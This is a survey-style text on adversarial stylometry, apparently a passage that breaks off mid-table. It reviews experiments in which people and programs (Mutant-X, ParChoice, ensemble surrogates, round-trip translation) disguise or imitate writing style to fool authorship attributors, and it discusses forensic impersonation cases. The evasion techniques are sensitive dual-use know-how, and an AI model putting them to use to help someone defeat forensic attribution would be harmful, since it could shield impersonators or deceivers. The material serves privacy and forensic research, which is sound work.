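Swapping "while" and "whilst" in every text removes no evidence about the author, because the best attributor can treat "while" as a sign of Madison. If the editor instead writes "while" everywhere, the word choice no longer carries any evidence, and no attributor could do better than the attacked one. When the editor swaps the words in 75% of the texts, the attacked attributor loses 60 points of accuracy, 20 because evidence is lost and 40 because it misreads the evidence that remains. If the editor swapped them in a random half of the texts, the word would be useless even to someone who knew the method.

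An edit that depends on the true author can add evidence about who wrote the text. Suppose there are two candidate authors, and both revise every text until the attributor assigns it to the other. The attack success rate is then 100%, but an investigator who knows about the revisions can always identify the author by reversing the attributor's answer. This method fails if only some writers revise their texts, and it is much weaker with 20 candidates, because ruling out one leaves 19.

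Nobody can build the best possible attributor, but if any real one succeeds on the edited texts, those texts still contain evidence of who wrote them. Researchers can look for one by retraining an attributor on edited texts. Failure is much weaker evidence that the edits removed every trace of authorship, because a different attributor might have succeeded.

Early experiments with round-trip translation suggest how much the choice of attributor matters. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, report that in a study by Brennan and colleagues, translating texts into another language and back lowered the success rate of two attributors from about 65% to 50%. Caliskan and Greenstadt selected style features specifically for translated text, and their attributors still recognised 92% of the authors on average. The two studies used different attributors and test conditions,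 so the gap between their results doesn't measure b − c, but the second result shows that translation left plenty of evidence of authorship in those texts.

### How much a rewrite can hide

Some rewriting does put a limit on every possible attributor. Let A be the author, M the meaning of the original and X′ the new text. The mutual information I(A; M) is the amount by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about A, measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. If the rewriter sees only M and knows nothing else about the author, then

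I(A; X′) ≤ I(A; M).

This is the data-processing inequality, and it follows from writing the information in M and X′ together in two ways:

I(A; M) + I(A; X′ | M) = I(A; X′) + I(A; M | X′).

The second term on the left is the information X′ adds about the author once M is known. It is zero because the rewriter worked only from M. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(A; X′) can't exceed I(A; M). The theorem is standard, but the conclusion about disguised authorship is a deduction from it, not an experimental finding.

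A text's meaning may identify its writer. Suppose that 16 employees are equally likely to have written a leaked memo, but it describes a meeting that only four of them attended. That detail supplies two bits of information, reducing 16 suspects to four. If a rewrite removes all evidence of style but still describes the meeting, and the meaning contains no other clue, the best attributor will be right one time in four. To lower that rate, the writer would have to leave out the meeting.

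Real rewriters rarely meet the condition. A human editor or a translation program reads the author's wording, and may keep a 60-word sentence as one sentence or preserve an unusual order of points. It is also unclear what M includes. If it includes emphasis, choice of examples and the order of an argument, it may contain much of what people call style. Gröndahl and Asokan note that linguists who study idiolects, the varieties of a language that individuals speak, have often focused on differences in meaning.

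Fernandes, Dras and McIver (2018), in *Generalised Differential Privacy for Text Document Processing*, come closest to this argument. They suppose that two people write two documents and that a program alters both. If nobody can then tell the altered documents apart by any means, nobody can tell which of the two people wrote either original. Their method adds controlled randomness, as differential privacy does for databases. It treats a document as a bag of words and replaces each word at random, usually with one of similar meaning. For two documents b and b′ of N words each, the method K guarantees that

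P(K(b) = z) ≤ e^(εN·E(b, b′)) × P(K(b′) = z)

for every possible output z. E is the average distance in meaning between the words of b and b′ when they are paired as closely as possible, and a smaller ε means more randomness.

Fernandes and her co-authors calculate E for three four-word documents. "President greets press Chicago" is 2.816 from "Chief speaks media Illinois" and 4.121 from "Chef breaks cooking record". If ε is 0.1, an output is at most 3.1 times as likely to come from one political document as from the other, so an investigator who starts with even odds can become at most about 76% sure. For the president and chef documents, those limits are 5.2 times and about 84%. The guarantee is weaker by design for documents on different subjects, because the output is supposed to preserve the subject.

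The protection also weakens as documents get longer, because N is in the exponent. For two 200-word documents at the same average distance, ε would have to be 50 times smaller to give the same protection, and the extra randomness would destroy much more of the meaning. The output is also a bag of words, which may be useful for sorting documents by topic, but a whistleblower couldn't publish it.

### Safety, soundness and sensibleness

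Hiding the author is only one of the things a disguised text has to do. Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2016), in *Author Obfuscation*, judged disguises by three criteria, which PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics, used for its contests. According to PAN's *Author Masking*, obfuscation software is

- **safe** if a forensic analysis of its output doesn't reveal the original author,
- **sound** if its output is textually entailed with the original, which means roughly that one follows from the other, and
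- **sensible** if its output is inconspicuous.

A program can be safe, sound or sensible without being the other two. Returning the text unchanged is sound and sensible but not safe, while replacing it with a readable text on an unrelated subject is safe and sensible but not sound.

Two entries in the 2016 contest, which Gröndahl and Asokan describe, show the trade-off between hiding the author and preserving the text. Mansoorizadeh and colleagues replaced at most one word per sentence with a synonym. The evaluators rated the meaning of all the texts they checked as "correct" or "passable", but the program hid the author in only 14% to 25% of cases, depending on the collection. Mihaylova and colleagues changed much more, splitting and merging parts of the text as well as replacing them. Their program hid the author in 36% to 49% of cases, the best result in the contest, but the evaluators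 found the output practically unreadable.

The purpose of the disguise determines which criterion can be relaxed. An anonymous whistleblower may not mind if readers notice the odd wording, but a forger whose text looks altered has failed. Soundness can also be defined more or less strictly. "The accountant resigned on Tuesday" entails "An employee resigned", so the shorter sentence is sound if it only has to follow from the original, but not if it has to be a full paraphrase. The difference matters for the leaked memo, where leaving out a detail is the only way to get below four suspects.

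PAN had people review the texts for soundness and sensibleness, but it tested safety with automatic authorship verifiers. In 2018 it named four, including the best performer from 2015. Fooling all four doesn't establish safety as PAN defines it, because the definition refers to forensic analysis in general and a better verifier might still find the author. *Author Obfuscation Using Generalised Differential Privacy* (Fernandes, Dras and McIver, 2018) makes a related objection, that earlier methods depend on assumptions about what the adversary knows, so it is hard to work out how much privacy they give.

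### Adversaries, labels and long texts

Attribution is also a useful test case because many people want to hide who they are, whereas few have a reason to disguise the sentiment of a film review. Besides the whistleblowers and harassers already mentioned, some people run several accounts and pretend that different people own them. Gröndahl and Asokan report that Solorio and colleagues detected such accounts among Wikipedia commenters with 68% accuracy. Afroz and colleagues linked accounts belonging to the same person on an underground forum. They found 82% of the true links, and 85% of the links they made were right. Spammers are also determined to evade classifiers, but they don't usually need to protect a personal identity that carries over from one message to the next.

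Attributors often have many labels to choose from and little text for each. Zheng and colleagues, for example, used 20 authors with 30 to 92 articles each, and each article was only 84 to 346 words long. Their attributor used character, word, syntactic, structural and topic features and was right 97.69% of the time. Researchers can vary the number of authors and the amount of text separately to test the prediction that less text makes an attributor easier to fool. With many authors, they can also compare hiding a writer's identity with imitating another chosen author.

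Attribution can also use very long texts, which offer more places to edit. In *The Sensitivity of Word Embeddings-based Author Detection Models to Semantic-preserving Adversarial Perturbations*, Duncan, Fallas and colleagues (2021) divided crime novels by Agatha Christie, Arthur Conan Doyle and Mary Roberts Rinehart into pieces of up to 350, 1,400 or 3,500 words. Their program could replace up to 20% of the words with synonyms. In a published 81-word sample, it changed nine words. At that rate, a 3,500-word piece would contain nearly 400 edits.

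Some of the nine substitutions are good, such as "somewhat" for "slightly" and "unwavering" for "steadfast". Others don't fit their context. "With all possible speed" became "with all potential speed", and "closely" became "intimately" in a description of mothers clutching their children. Length also helps the attributor, because every passage the editor leaves unchanged adds evidence. A 20-word film review may have one revealing word, but someone disguising a novel has to conceal hundreds of small habits.

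Another of Duncan's edits converted Rinehart's text between American and British English. Rinehart was American and the other two authors were British, so American spelling is a real clue among these three candidates. If an attributor relied on spelling and failed after the conversion, it would have failed at least partly because the edit removed real evidence.

### Topic and the question of stable style

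Knowing who wrote each text doesn't guarantee that the attributor learned anything about style. If one candidate writes about football and another about tax, subject words are enough to separate them. An attributor that relies on these words will look robust when an editor changes only function words, but it may fail when the football writer writes about tax. Gröndahl and Asokan note that punctuation and grammatical structure, like function words, depend little on content, but researchers don't agree on which features to use.

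Even punctuation can mislead an attributor. Juola and colleagues ran more than three million experiments on one set of texts, and punctuation features gave the best results. Juola thinks this is probably because the texts happened to differ widely in their quotation marks and other symbols. An editor could defeat an attributor that relies on such features by standardising the quotation marks, without changing anything most readers would call style.

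A deeper doubt is whether each author has a unique style that largely persists across texts, even when the subject changes, as the Human Stylome Hypothesis claims. Gröndahl and Asokan consider this uncertain. People shift their style with the occasion, and the sociolinguist William Labov wrote that "There are no single style speakers". When Neal and colleagues clustered texts written by 1,000 authors, they found only 16 clusters and no clear separation between the authors. Perhaps the clusters are general ways of writing that many people share, with each person using several. But Gröndahl and Asokan point out that this is hard to test if the clusters are the only evidence for these shared styles.

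Shared styles alone can't explain the success of authorship attribution. An attributor that could distinguish only 16 styles among 1,000 equally likely authors would be right at most 1.6% of the time, because it could name only one author for each style. By the same reasoning, Narayanan and colleagues' success rate of over 20% with 100,000 bloggers requires at least 20,000 distinguishable patterns. They mostly used features that don't depend on subject, such as word lengths, punctuation and function words. However, posts on one blog tend to share a format and an occasion as well as an author, so the result is better evidence that writers differ from one another than that each writer keeps the same style everywhere.

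Attribution requires only that the candidates, say 20 suspects, differ from one another in the kind of text under investigation, not that each has a unique style. Gröndahl and Asokan therefore treat it as a realistic threat to privacy, especially when there are few candidates, even though they doubt the general hypothesis. The kind of text also matters in attack experiments, so researchers need unedited texts from the same occasion as the edited ones. If an attributor trained on someone's work reports fails on that person's disguised blog post, the disguise may have had no effect, because the attributor might have failed on the undisguised post too.

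### Who wrote a rewritten text

The fixed label becomes less clear as the editing gets heavier. A particular person still wrote the original, but that person may not have chosen any of the words in the new version. A complete machine rewrite violates the requirement that nobody else has thoroughly revised the text, and arguably the requirement that it have a single author. Wang describes the attribution of texts with several authors as understudied.

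When one person rewrites another's text, the writer of the original didn't choose the final words. Suppose an employee drafts a complaint and a colleague rewrites it from beginning to end. An attributor that names the colleague is wrong if the label means the source of the complaint, but right if it means the person whose style is on the page. Attributors are trained on texts where these are the same person, so their training doesn't determine which one they should name here. Researchers have to define the label before they can count errors on rewritten text. For someone trying to stay anonymous, the relevant label is usually the original writer.

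## People disguising their own style: experiments and forensic cases

In the best-known experiments on disguise, people hid their style while writing something new, instead of altering a text they had already written. The essays aren't strictly adversarial examples, because there is no original version that the attributor got right. Writing a new text is closer to how an anonymous writer would work, but it makes it harder to tell how much of an attributor's failure comes from the disguise.

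### Two experiments with untrained writers

Early research on disguise altered measurements of texts rather than the texts themselves. Wang describes a 2006 study of the *Federalist Papers* in which Kacmarcik and Gamon changed the word frequencies that an attributor uses. Changes equivalent to 14 words per thousand were enough to alter the attributor's conclusion. But Kacmarcik and Gamon never produced an edited essay, so it is unclear whether a writer could have made those changes and kept the text readable.

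*Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (Brennan and Greenstadt, 2009) reports an experiment with 15 people. Each participant supplied about 5,000 words of earlier formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote two new 500-word passages. In the first, they described their neighbourhood to a friend who had never been there, and tried to hide their identity in any way they liked. For the second, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described their own day in the third person, imitating his style. The imitation came second because participants who had just imitated McCarthy might have done it again when asked to hide their style. The participants had no training in stylometry and spent only 30 to 40 minutes on the task.

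Brennan and Greenstadt tested three attribution methods on sets of two to five candidate authors. Signature, a free program, compared word lengths, letters and punctuation. A neural network used a few simple measures, such as sentence length and the number of different words. The third method looked for words that the disputed text shared with each candidate's writing, and gave more weight to words with many synonyms because the writer had passed over more alternatives. On ordinary writing, the three methods were right 95%, 78.5% and about 92% of the time, in that order.

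The attribution methods did about as well as guessing on the disguised passages. Signature did slightly better with two candidates, at 62.5%, but this test used only four pairs of authors. If each author's disguised passage counted once, that is five correct out of eight, one more than expected from guessing.

The imitations fooled the attribution methods even more often. On average, each method identified the true author less than 5% of the time, and the methods attributed most of the imitations to McCarthy. This low figure suggests that McCarthy was among the candidates. Without him, a method choosing between two participants who both sounded like him would still be right about half the time.

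In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) repeated the experiment with 45 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, keeping only those of the 100 submissions that followed the instructions. Each participant supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier writing, and the neighbourhood description was this time presented as part of a college application. For each number of candidates from 5 to 40, in steps of five, the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 randomly chosen sets of authors.

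They kept the neural network and the synonym method but replaced Signature with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the authors by the widest margin it can. It used 557 measurements, 403 of them frequencies of function words. On ordinary writing it was the most accurate of the three methods. With 40 candidates, it was right about 82% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The neural network was right 63% of the time with the fewest candidates and 25% with the most.

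Disguise again reduced the accuracy of all three methods to about chance, although the support vector machine stayed slightly above it. When the researchers added McCarthy as a candidate, the methods attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The support vector machine was generally half as likely as the others to make this mistake.

Many participants said they had hidden their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and the disguised passages did have shorter sentences and simpler words than the earlier writing. But a description of a street would probably be simpler than an academic essay even if its author wasn't hiding anything. Brennan and colleagues make a similar point about the imitations, which contained more personal pronouns, probably because the task required the third person.

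### Why the drop in accuracy needs a control

The same problem affects the accuracy figures. To measure the attributors' normal accuracy, the researchers cut the earlier writing into passages of about 500 words, trained each attributor on nine-tenths of them, and tested it on the rest. Passages from the same essay could therefore be in both the training and test sets. The researchers compared this accuracy with the results for disguised passages on a new subject.

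Suppose that there are two candidates, a nurse who supplied essays on patient care and a historian who supplied essays on the American Civil War. An attributor might identify the author of 90 out of 100 passages just from words like "patient" and "army". If both then describe their neighbourhoods without any disguise, those words are no help, and the attributor might get only 60 out of 100 right. If they disguise their style as well, it might get 50. Compared with the earlier writing, the disguise seems to have cost the attributor 40 points, but 30 of those points came from the change of subject. (All these figures are invented.)

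Neither experiment had a control group who wrote about the new subject without trying to hide their style.

### The replication

In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026; preprint 2022), Wang, Juola and Riddell checked the 2012 results in two ways. They first repeated the analysis on the original texts by the 45 writers. Accuracy again fell sharply, and imitation again lowered it more than free disguise did. This confirmed the original calculations, but the data still lacked a control group.

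They therefore ran the experiment again in 2019 with 65 new participants from Mechanical Turk. Each participant wrote one essay describing their neighbourhood for a college application. The researchers randomly assigned 21 people to write normally, 27 to hide their style and 17 to imitate McCarthy. They also used Google Translate to turn the 21 normal essays into other languages and back into English. The table gives the percentage of essays the support vector machine attributed correctly.

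| Candidates | Guessing | No disguise | Own disguise | Imitating McCarthy | Translated through Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 48.9 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 36.6 | 14.0 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 32.3 | 7.4 | 19.4 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 30.2 | 4.3 | – | 19.6 |

With 20 candidates, the attributor got only 30.2% of the new, undisguised essays right, whereas it had got 82.1% of the original participants' earlier writing right even with 40 candidates. The two groups of writers differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap of about 52 points to the change of task. But much of the drop that Brennan and colleagues reported probably had nothing to do with disguise.

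People who hid their style were still harder to identify than people who wrote normally, which was the main claim of the original study. With 15 or 20 candidates, free disguise reduced the attributor's accuracy to about chance, as the 2012 paper had reported. However, imitation was less effective than free disguise, the reverse of the original result. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to imitate McCarthy when describing one's day than when describing a neighbourhood, or that the participants may have differed in skill.

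The paper's p-values, all below 0.001, overstate how certain these differences are. The tests compare accuracies across 1,000 random sets of candidates, and all the sets for the control group draw on the same 21 writers. With 20 candidates per set, any two of these sets share at least 19 writers, so the results are far from independent.

As a rough check, we can count each essay once. With 20 candidates, the attributor identified the writers of about 6 of the 21 normal essays and 1 of the 27 disguised ones. If disguise had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 2% of the time. With 15 candidates, it identified the writers of about 7 of the 21 normal essays and 3 of the 17 imitations, and a gap at least that large would occur about 24% of the time if imitation had no effect. The evidence that free disguise works is therefore fairly good, but this replication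 is too small to show whether imitation works.

### Translation into another language and back

Brennan and colleagues had dismissed machine translation as a disguise. They tested it on writing from an earlier group of 12 volunteers, using Google Translate and Bing Translator to translate through German, Japanese or both in turn. Accuracy fell from about 65% to about 50%, as mentioned earlier, for the neural network and a support vector machine, which both used only the simple measures here. The synonym method's accuracy hardly changed with Google's translations, going from 84.5% to 84.8% through Japanese and 80.5% through German.

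The attributor based on the choice of synonyms worked so well on translated text, even though the translation program makes its own choices, probably because it ignores the 319 most common English words and adds up the other words that two texts share. Many of these must be subject words, which a good translation keeps. If so, the method was partly recognising topics, and its result doesn't show that style survives translation.

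The 2012 translations also damaged the text. McCarthy's "the things you put into your head are there forever" came back from German as "the things that you are dead set on always there". Simpler sentences kept their meaning but often changed too little to hide who wrote them.

By the time of the replication, Google had replaced its statistical translation system with a neural one. With ten candidates, translation through Japanese lowered accuracy from 36.6% to 23.6%, almost as much as imitation did. German lowered it to 26.5%, and German followed by Japanese to 28.9%, so adding a second language didn't help. Major changes in meaning were now rare. The original conclusion about translation therefore no longer holds for this attributor, although an attributor built for translated texts might do better.

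Wang and colleagues point out that spelling mistakes can pass through translation unchanged, as "optomistic" did in one essay, and that a habitual mistake may identify its writer. They also warn that a whistleblower who uses an online translation service risks exposure if the employer or government monitors internet traffic, so the software would have to work offline.

People can also rewrite texts for each other. Wang and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Almishari and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rewrite other people's texts. The rewritten texts kept the meaning better than machine translations and were harder to attribute. This experiment is closer to an attack on a text classifier because each new text has an original. However, the writer has to trust a stranger with the original.

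### Detecting that a text is disguised

An investigator who can't identify the author of a disguised text may still be able to tell that it is disguised. Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt, in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (2012), trained classifiers to do this. They expected people who hide their style to change it in similar ways, such as by using shorter sentences and simpler words. Earlier studies had found the same changes in people who lie.

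Their collection contained ordinary and disguised writing by 68 people, including the 12 original volunteers. With 707 features, a support vector machine distinguished disguised from ordinary texts with an F1 score of 96.6%. The researchers also distinguished imitation from free disguise, with a score of 87%.

This result has the same weakness as the accuracy figures in the original disguise experiments. All the ordinary texts were school or work documents, and all the disguised ones described either a neighbourhood or somebody's day, so a classifier could separate the two groups by looking for words like "street" and "breakfast". Afroz and colleagues also ran experiments without the topic-related words, but sentence length and pronoun use also differ between a business report and a personal description.

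The control essays from the replication would allow a simple test, since their writers described neighbourhoods without disguising their style. If the detector labelled most of these essays as disguised, it would be detecting the assignment rather than disguise.

Afroz and colleagues also tested their detector on two other kinds of text. One was a set of winning entries from contests for imitating Ernest Hemingway and William Faulkner. The detector still recognised these as imitations, though less accurately, so it hadn't learned only the vocabulary of neighbourhoods. But it may have been recognising literary prose, since both the contest entries and the McCarthy imitations are written that way.

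The other was "A Gay Girl in Damascus", a blog in which an American man, Thomas MacMaster, posed as a Syrian woman called Amina Arraf. The detector worked less well on this long-running hoax than on the short exercises, while ordinary authorship attribution worked better. Perhaps a false style is hard to keep up for months, and MacMaster's own habits returned. The posts would then look less like a disguise and more like his other writing.

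Even a fairly accurate detector would be of limited use when disguise is rare. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports a small test on the original Brennan-Greenstadt texts in which the authorship program JGAAP correctly identified five of six deceptive documents and 22 of 28 honest ones. If 10 out of 1,000 forum posts were disguised, a program with the same accuracy would flag about 8 of the disguised posts and 212 of the honest ones, so about 96% of its warnings would be false.

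### Impersonation in criminal cases

Some murderers have imitated their victims' writing to make it seem that the victims were still alive. Zeng and Nini (2026) describe several cases in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then wrote emails to her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists found that he used them for a different syntactic function than she did.

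In a hypothetical example, one person might use a semicolon to join two complete sentences, while another might put it before a list. Counting semicolons wouldn't reveal this difference. The support vector machine in the 2012 experiment used semicolon frequency as a feature, so on that feature Starbuck's imitation would have made his emails look more like Debbie's. To catch the mistake, an attributor would need features that record what comes before and after each semicolon.

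Human analysts can look for such a feature after reading the texts, which gives them an advantage over a program with a fixed list but also creates a risk of bias. Any two sets of emails differ in some way, and an analyst who knows whom the police suspect may focus on the differences that point to that person. Grant and Grieve (2022), the two linguists on the case, explain in *The Starbuck Case* that they took separate roles in the analysis to address confirmation bias. Grant (2022) argues in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* that the field should test its protocols for answering the questions that arise in cases, not just its general methods.

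Other killers used their victims' phones. After the murders of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005, the killers texted the victims' families to mislead the investigations. In 2009 Christopher Birks murdered his wife Amanda and used her phone to text himself and some of her friends. According to Zeng and Nini, these impersonations and Starbuck's fooled some of the recipients for a time but couldn't withstand detailed linguistic analysis. The recipients had less reason to be suspicious than an investigator would, since the messages came from the victim's own phone or email account.

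These cases show that people imitate others' style for serious purposes, and that copying a noticeable habit can leave other differences in place. We can't estimate from them how often imitation succeeds, because an impersonator who fools everyone is never investigated and so never appears in the forensic literature.

Successful disguises occasionally come to light when someone involved reveals them. Brennan and colleagues quote a 2011 book by Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former WikiLeaks spokesman. He wrote that the same two people had been behind all the organisation's press releases, document summaries and correspondence, although it claimed to have many more volunteers. He thought that running the documents through a stylometry program could have exposed this.

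## Automated edits against authorship classifiers

People who disguise their own writing have to guess which habits give them away, but a program can measure those habits and test each edit on an authorship classifier. The earliest method showed the writer which words to use more or less often, while later programs rewrite the text themselves.

### Fourteen words in the *Federalist Papers*

In *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006) accepted that Madison wrote the 12 disputed Federalist papers and imagined that he wanted to hide it. Hamilton was the only other candidate, so hiding Madison's authorship meant making a classifier attribute the papers to Hamilton.

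A program chose the words to change by repeatedly searching for the single word, and the frequency threshold for it, that best separated Hamilton's 51 known essays from Madison's 14. After each search, it recorded the word and removed it from the list. The first three words it found were "upon", "whilst" and "on". Madison could edit the words in the order they were found, using each threshold to decide how much to change that word's frequency.

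Adjusting the ten highest-ranked words left half of the disputed papers attributed to Madison. A rare word can separate the known essays well but hardly occur in the essay that needs editing, so Kacmarcik and Gamon kept only words that Hamilton or Madison used at least about once per 1,000 words. This left 35 words, and adjusting the first 14 was enough to get all 12 papers assigned to Hamilton. The attributor was a support vector machine that used 30 words from Mosteller and Wallace's study, and its confidence in Madison fell by 84% on average. It had assigned No. 55 to Hamilton before any change, so the adjustments flipped 11 labels.

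The list for No. 49 had 42 changes: six more uses of "upon", nine fewer of "on", seven more of "to", six more of "in" and smaller changes to other words. Deletions and insertions count separately, so changing "on" to "upon" six times accounts for 12 of the 42. Finding natural places for seven more uses of "to" would be harder, and Kacmarcik and Gamon never edited an actual essay.

The reported average of 14.2 changes per 1,000 words is probably too low. Kacmarcik and Gamon give No. 49 a length of 3,849 words, which seems too high. In an essay of that length, 16 uses of "on" would be below the threshold of 4.312 per 1,000 words, yet the listed changes reduce the count to 7. The thresholds for "on" and "there" fit the listed changes only if the essay has between about 1,620 and 1,720 words, which makes its 42 changes about 25 per 1,000 words. If the other essays' lengths are too high by a similar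 factor, perhaps because the count included spaces and punctuation, the average is roughly 30.

The same adjustments worked against four other support vector machines, each using a different list of words. Confidence that Madison was the author fell by 99% for a model that used only "upon", "our" and "are", and by 75% for one that used 70 function words. A classifier with few features is easy to fool because a writer can adjust all of them.

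A more thorough method still identified Madison as the author. In "unmasking", which Koppel and Schler introduced in 2004, an investigator trains a classifier to tell two sets of texts apart, removes the words it relies on most, and trains it again. Accuracy falls slowly if the sets have different authors, because many small differences remain, and quickly if they have the same author, because the classifier relied mostly on a few superficial differences. The adjusted papers still showed the quick fall when compared with Madison's known essays, though less clearly than the originals did. Adjusting all 35 words hid his authorship better but required nearly twice as many changes.

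Kacmarcik and Gamon suggested that a tool could guide a writer through such changes. McDonald and colleagues later built one, Anonymouth, which identifies a writer's distinctive features and suggests edits. *A Girl Has No Name* (Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues, 2019) reports that eight of the ten people who tried Anonymouth hid their authorship, but they had to make the edits by hand.

### Mutant-X

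Mahmood and colleagues automated the edits with Mutant-X, which uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidate solutions, alters them at random and selects the best. Mutant-X needs no other writing by the author, but it must be able to query an attributor that returns a probability for each candidate.

1. The program makes variants of the text by replacing randomly chosen words with close neighbours in a word embedding that keeps words of opposite sentiment apart. One alteration can replace up to 5% of the words, or 25 in a 500-word text.
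2. It also crosses some variants, combining part of one with part of another.
3. It scores every variant on two things, the fall in the attributor's confidence in the true author and the similarity to the original.
4. It keeps the best variants and returns to step 1, stopping when the attributor names somebody else or after 25 rounds.

The similarity measure is METEOR, which counts the words and phrases that two texts share and gives credit for synonyms. It runs from 0 to 1. In the score, similarity has a weight of 0.25 and the fall in confidence 0.75. Suppose the attributor starts with a confidence of 0.90. One variant has a similarity of 0.95 and lowers the confidence to 0.80, while another has a similarity of 0.80 and lowers it to 0.60. In a simplified version of the calculation, the scores are

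0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.31 and 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.43,

so the program prefers the second. (The similarities and confidences are invented.) With these weights, a further fall of 0.1 in confidence makes up for a loss of 0.3 in similarity.

The greedy searches described earlier commit to one swap at a time. Mutant-X keeps several versions, so a swap that helps only in combination with another is more likely to be kept. This requires many queries. With 100 new variants in each of 25 rounds, the program may submit 2,500 versions of one text.

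Mahmood and colleagues tested Mutant-X on two collections of texts, against a neural network and a more traditional classifier that used Writeprints, a widely used set of style measurements covering letters, punctuation, function words and parts of speech. One collection contained passages of about 500 words by the 45 people from the 2012 disguise experiment, from which they took sets of 5 and 10 authors. Mutant-X lowered the classifiers' accuracy by between 12% and 64%, with a mean of 37%. The largest drop came with five authors. Three leading programs from the PAN contests lowered accuracy by 14% on average.

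Mutant-X also kept the texts more similar to the originals, with a mean METEOR score of 0.51 compared with 0.38 for the contest programs. In a later experiment by Gröndahl and Asokan, rules that only removed commas, switched between forms such as "not" and "n't", and exchanged similar auxiliary verbs gave scores of no more than 0.67, so a score of 0.51 doesn't mean that half the meaning is gone. METEOR can rank programs that edit the same texts, but like the automatic checks in attacks on film reviews, it can't show that a reader would find the meaning unchanged.

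An investigator might also notice that a program has altered the text. In *A Girl Has A Name* (2020), Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan studied how to detect this kind of obfuscation and concluded that writers need stealthier methods.

### What the writer knows about the attributor

An employer looking for the source of a leaked memo won't let its employees test drafts on the attributor. Wang assumes the writer has no control over the opponent's data, model or training. The writer may not even know who the other candidates are. A published memo also stays available for years, so the attributor that eventually identifies its writer may not exist when the writer edits it.

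The writer therefore has to test edits on a substitute for the opponent's attributor. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, call this substitute a surrogate and distinguish four conditions by how it compares with the attributor.

| | Same training texts | Different training texts |
|---|---|---|
| **Same type of classifier** | Query access | Architecture access |
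| **Different type of classifier** | Data access | Surrogate access |

With query access, the writer can test drafts on the opposing attributor itself, as Mutant-X does. Kacmarcik and Gamon had data access, because they used decision trees to pick which words to change and tested the changes on support vector machines trained on the same essays. An employee has only surrogate access if they train a support vector machine on colleagues' public posts while the employer trains a neural network on internal reports. Gröndahl and Asokan consider surrogate access the most realistic condition.

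Mutant-X is much less effective when the opponent uses a different attributor from the one used to guide its edits. Mahmood and colleagues report this themselves, and they tested changes to the classifier type, features and training data.

An edit can't affect an attributor that ignores both the original word and its replacement. Duncan and colleagues replaced every "I" in Agatha Christie's novels with "myself", which is usually ungrammatical. Their attributor averaged the word vectors in each passage, using a row of zeros for each stop word (a very common word that many programs ignore). Stop lists usually contain both "I" and "myself", and with such a list this edit would not change the average. An attributor that counted pronouns would register a large change.

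### Choosing among many paraphrases

Gröndahl and Asokan's own program, ParChoice, first generates many paraphrases of a sentence. A grammar tool can turn "John saw Mary" into "Mary was seen by John", and hand-written rules remove commas or swap forms such as "nobody" and "no-one". Two databases supply synonyms and longer paraphrases, such as "I regret" for "I am sorry". The program can also add misspellings found in the writing of the person it is imitating. It combines these edits, so five independent yes-or-no choices give 32 versions. It then uses the surrogate to pick the version that looks most like the target style. The list of paraphrases doesn't depend on the surrogate, so the program can work under any of the four conditions.

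Many of the tests concerned author profiling, in which a classifier predicts a characteristic of the writer, such as gender or age, instead of a name. The texts were single sentences from restaurant reviews and blogs. In the weakest condition, the surrogate was a simple word-count classifier trained on separate texts amounting to 15% of the opponent's training data. ParChoice's METEOR scores were between 0.41 and 0.51 in every condition with a surrogate. Two neural networks trained to rewrite text in another style scored 0.21 or less. A third matched ParChoice on the two large collections but scored only about 0.2 on the small ones. Gröndahl and Asokan read samples of the output and found that all three networks preserved the content only when they copied the sentence exactly.

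ParChoice can also imitate a specific author. When it imitated one of five candidate bloggers, the attributor identified that blogger as the author in up to 75% of cases. But ParChoice's rules don't always preserve meaning. They treat "should", "ought" and "must" as equivalent, so in a whistleblower's complaint, "The company must report the leak" could become "The company should report the leak", which is advice rather than an obligation.

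On the longer passages from the 2012 experiment, Mutant-X fooled the attributor more often than ParChoice but changed the meaning more. Running ParChoice first, then Mutant-X only on the texts that the attributor still identified, worked best. This combination hid the author more often than either program alone and damaged the texts less than Mutant-X alone. In all these document tests, the writer could query the attributor. An opponent who knows which program the writer used can also retrain the attributor on its output, a defence that a later section covers.

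### Practising on several attributors at once

A writer who doesn't know which attributor they will face can test edits against several. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues, 2021) replaces the attributor inside Mutant-X with an ensemble of ten linear support vector machines that vote. Each is trained on 30 randomly chosen Writeprints features.

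A single classifier can rely heavily on a few features. Haroon and colleagues found that the five most important features differed between a support vector machine and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The support vector machine relied on "by", "and", "was", "in" and "that", while the forest's top five included "is", "had", the letter "a" and the digit 1. Edits that remove uses of "by" may therefore fool the support vector machine but hardly affect the forest. In the ensemble, classifiers that never receive the count of "by" must rely on other features, so an edit has to disturb a wider range of writing habits to change the result of the vote.

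The researchers used the same 45 writers in groups of five. They ran Mutant-X with each of the three internal attributors and tested its output on eleven opposing attributors. The table gives the percentage of edited texts that were misattributed, for some of the eleven and averaged over all eleven. Each column corresponds to one internal attributor.

| Opposing attributor | Support vector machine | Random forest | Ensemble |
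|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 93.7 | 26.2 | 61.0 |
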